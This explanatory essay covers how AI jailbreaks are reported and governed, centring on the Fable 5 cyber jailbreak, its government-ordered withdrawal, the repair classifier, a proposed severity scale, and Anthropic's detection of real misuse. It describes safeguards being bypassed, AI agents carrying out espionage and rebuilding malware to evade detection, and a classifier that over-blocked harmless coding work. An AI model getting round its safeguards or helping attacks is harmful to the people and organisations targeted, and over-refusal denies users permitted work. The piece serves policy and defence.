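Google argues that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's retraining results support their view, at least for attacks that resemble earlier ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them.

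OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants can't publish their findings without the company's consent, even after the flaw is fixed, and it is unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. The company also grades each report itself, usually by criteria the researcher can't see, even though it has an interest in rating the problem as minor.

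Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading criteria and let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and set a deadline for a fix. It would be based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. Jailbreaks are harder to publish safely because a technique that no longer works on one model may still work on others, so the proposal would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

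Anthropic already runs a channel that is more open than the one for weapons. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 through HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but they don't get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic made this channel more open because the US government had just forced it to withdraw Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak.

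### How Anthropic came to withdraw Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the hacker had bypassed only the model's refusals, not the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had failed almost immediately.

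A report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had much greater consequences. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

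Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and quotes a source familiar with the company as saying the demand came without warning. An Anthropic source said officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat.

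Anthropic received an order placing both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security policy institute CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

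### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tried the same tasks on weaker models and reports that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic also warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

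Officials were more concerned about what the underlying model could do. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not match Mythos's level. The government reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

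Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the Amazon report that Anthropic gave her. She thought the response was far out of proportion and that the model had done the kind of work defenders need. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that some AI models might need export restrictions, but wanted clear rules and consistent standards for imposing them.

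Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in the Amazon report were not especially dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the technique. The flaws were simple and already known, so finding them doesn't show what the technique might have obtained from Fable 5 on a harder task. CNAS also points out that, according to Fable 5's model card, the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Officials therefore had some reason to worry that a narrow bypass might become a broader one.

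That worry was a clearer reason for a quick investigation than for the order. Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence from the government when it shut the models down. If so, a repair within 90 minutes would have been very difficult.

### The repair

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. Anthropic says that when the classifier misses, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

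The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Moussouris was right about the original answers, the fix blocked something that posed little danger and made Fable 5 less useful to defenders. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these errors.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after the suspension. This was longer than the one to ten days Anthropic had allowed for adjusting a classifier, but the company also had to satisfy the government before restoring access.

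Anthropic promised to involve the government earlier in future by letting officials test both the model and its safeguards before a major release. It also promised to notify them of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response. The company said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because the government and Anthropic had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the four-axis Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

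| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The model gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
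| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The scale is roughly exponential, so each level is several times as serious as the one below. If each were five times as serious, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while getting a model to repeat a standard example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

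Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no repair is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. The rule stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one. But the developer could still give low scores on the individual axes, so self-grading remains a problem.

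Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on what other tools can do. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker could have entered a huge number of systems that nobody was yet defending. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects it. Anthropic would stop scoring at that point and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

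This is also Anthropic's argument about the Amazon report. If weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did, the capability gain was close to zero. The argument is reasonable, but the company made it about its own product and then made it part of the scale. Like xAI's comparison of Grok 4.20 with rival models, a moving baseline also makes a failure look less serious once another model offers the same ability.

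A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS had proposed a similar scale that would also account for whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. This would give the government its own evidence about what other models can do, and developers would no longer be the only ones assessing their own failures.

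### What real misuse shows about detection

Unlike researchers, who report jailbreaks so that the developer will fix them, attackers try to stay unnoticed. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude to carry out attacks largely autonomously. Less than a year later, Anthropic was finding the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including criminals working alone.

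Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and misuse of biology. In each case, Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

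By then, some of the attackers had already done serious damage. A Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any that was detected. In a separate set of cases, criminals took over a company's entire cloud system about three hours after using a single stolen credential, so even a same-day ban by Anthropic would have been too late for that company.

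Account bans are also less effective when attackers use somebody else's account. One criminal stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking customers' identities wouldn't have prevented this, because the key belonged to a legitimate business. To catch this kind of misuse, a provider has to notice a change in how the account is used.

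Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It studied how the account holders had worked, then updated its classifiers and probes to detect the behaviour it associated with the most dangerous users. The company can therefore find misuse and learn from it, but nobody knows what share it finds because the attackers it missed can't be counted.

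The same problem makes it hard to judge Fable's safeguards from this record. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the attackers used its less capable models instead. This fits the claim that the stronger safeguards work. But Fable 5 was open to the public for only about 65 of the 274 days the September report covers, so attackers had much less time to misuse it. The cases also show that models less capable than Fable can already help attackers do a great deal of harm.

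### Holding back new models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause has delayed some launches and will last until the company improves the classifiers. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also describes a pause on new models, so customers should still be able to use those already on sale.

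Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, to improve its security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

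*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines these steps with a proposal for legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks of their commercial models and outsiders to test those models. According to Ortutay, the proposal would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law could require a company to hold back a model even if its competitors were ready to release theirs.

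In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked and improved the filter afterwards. This time, it has paused releases to improve the classifiers first.
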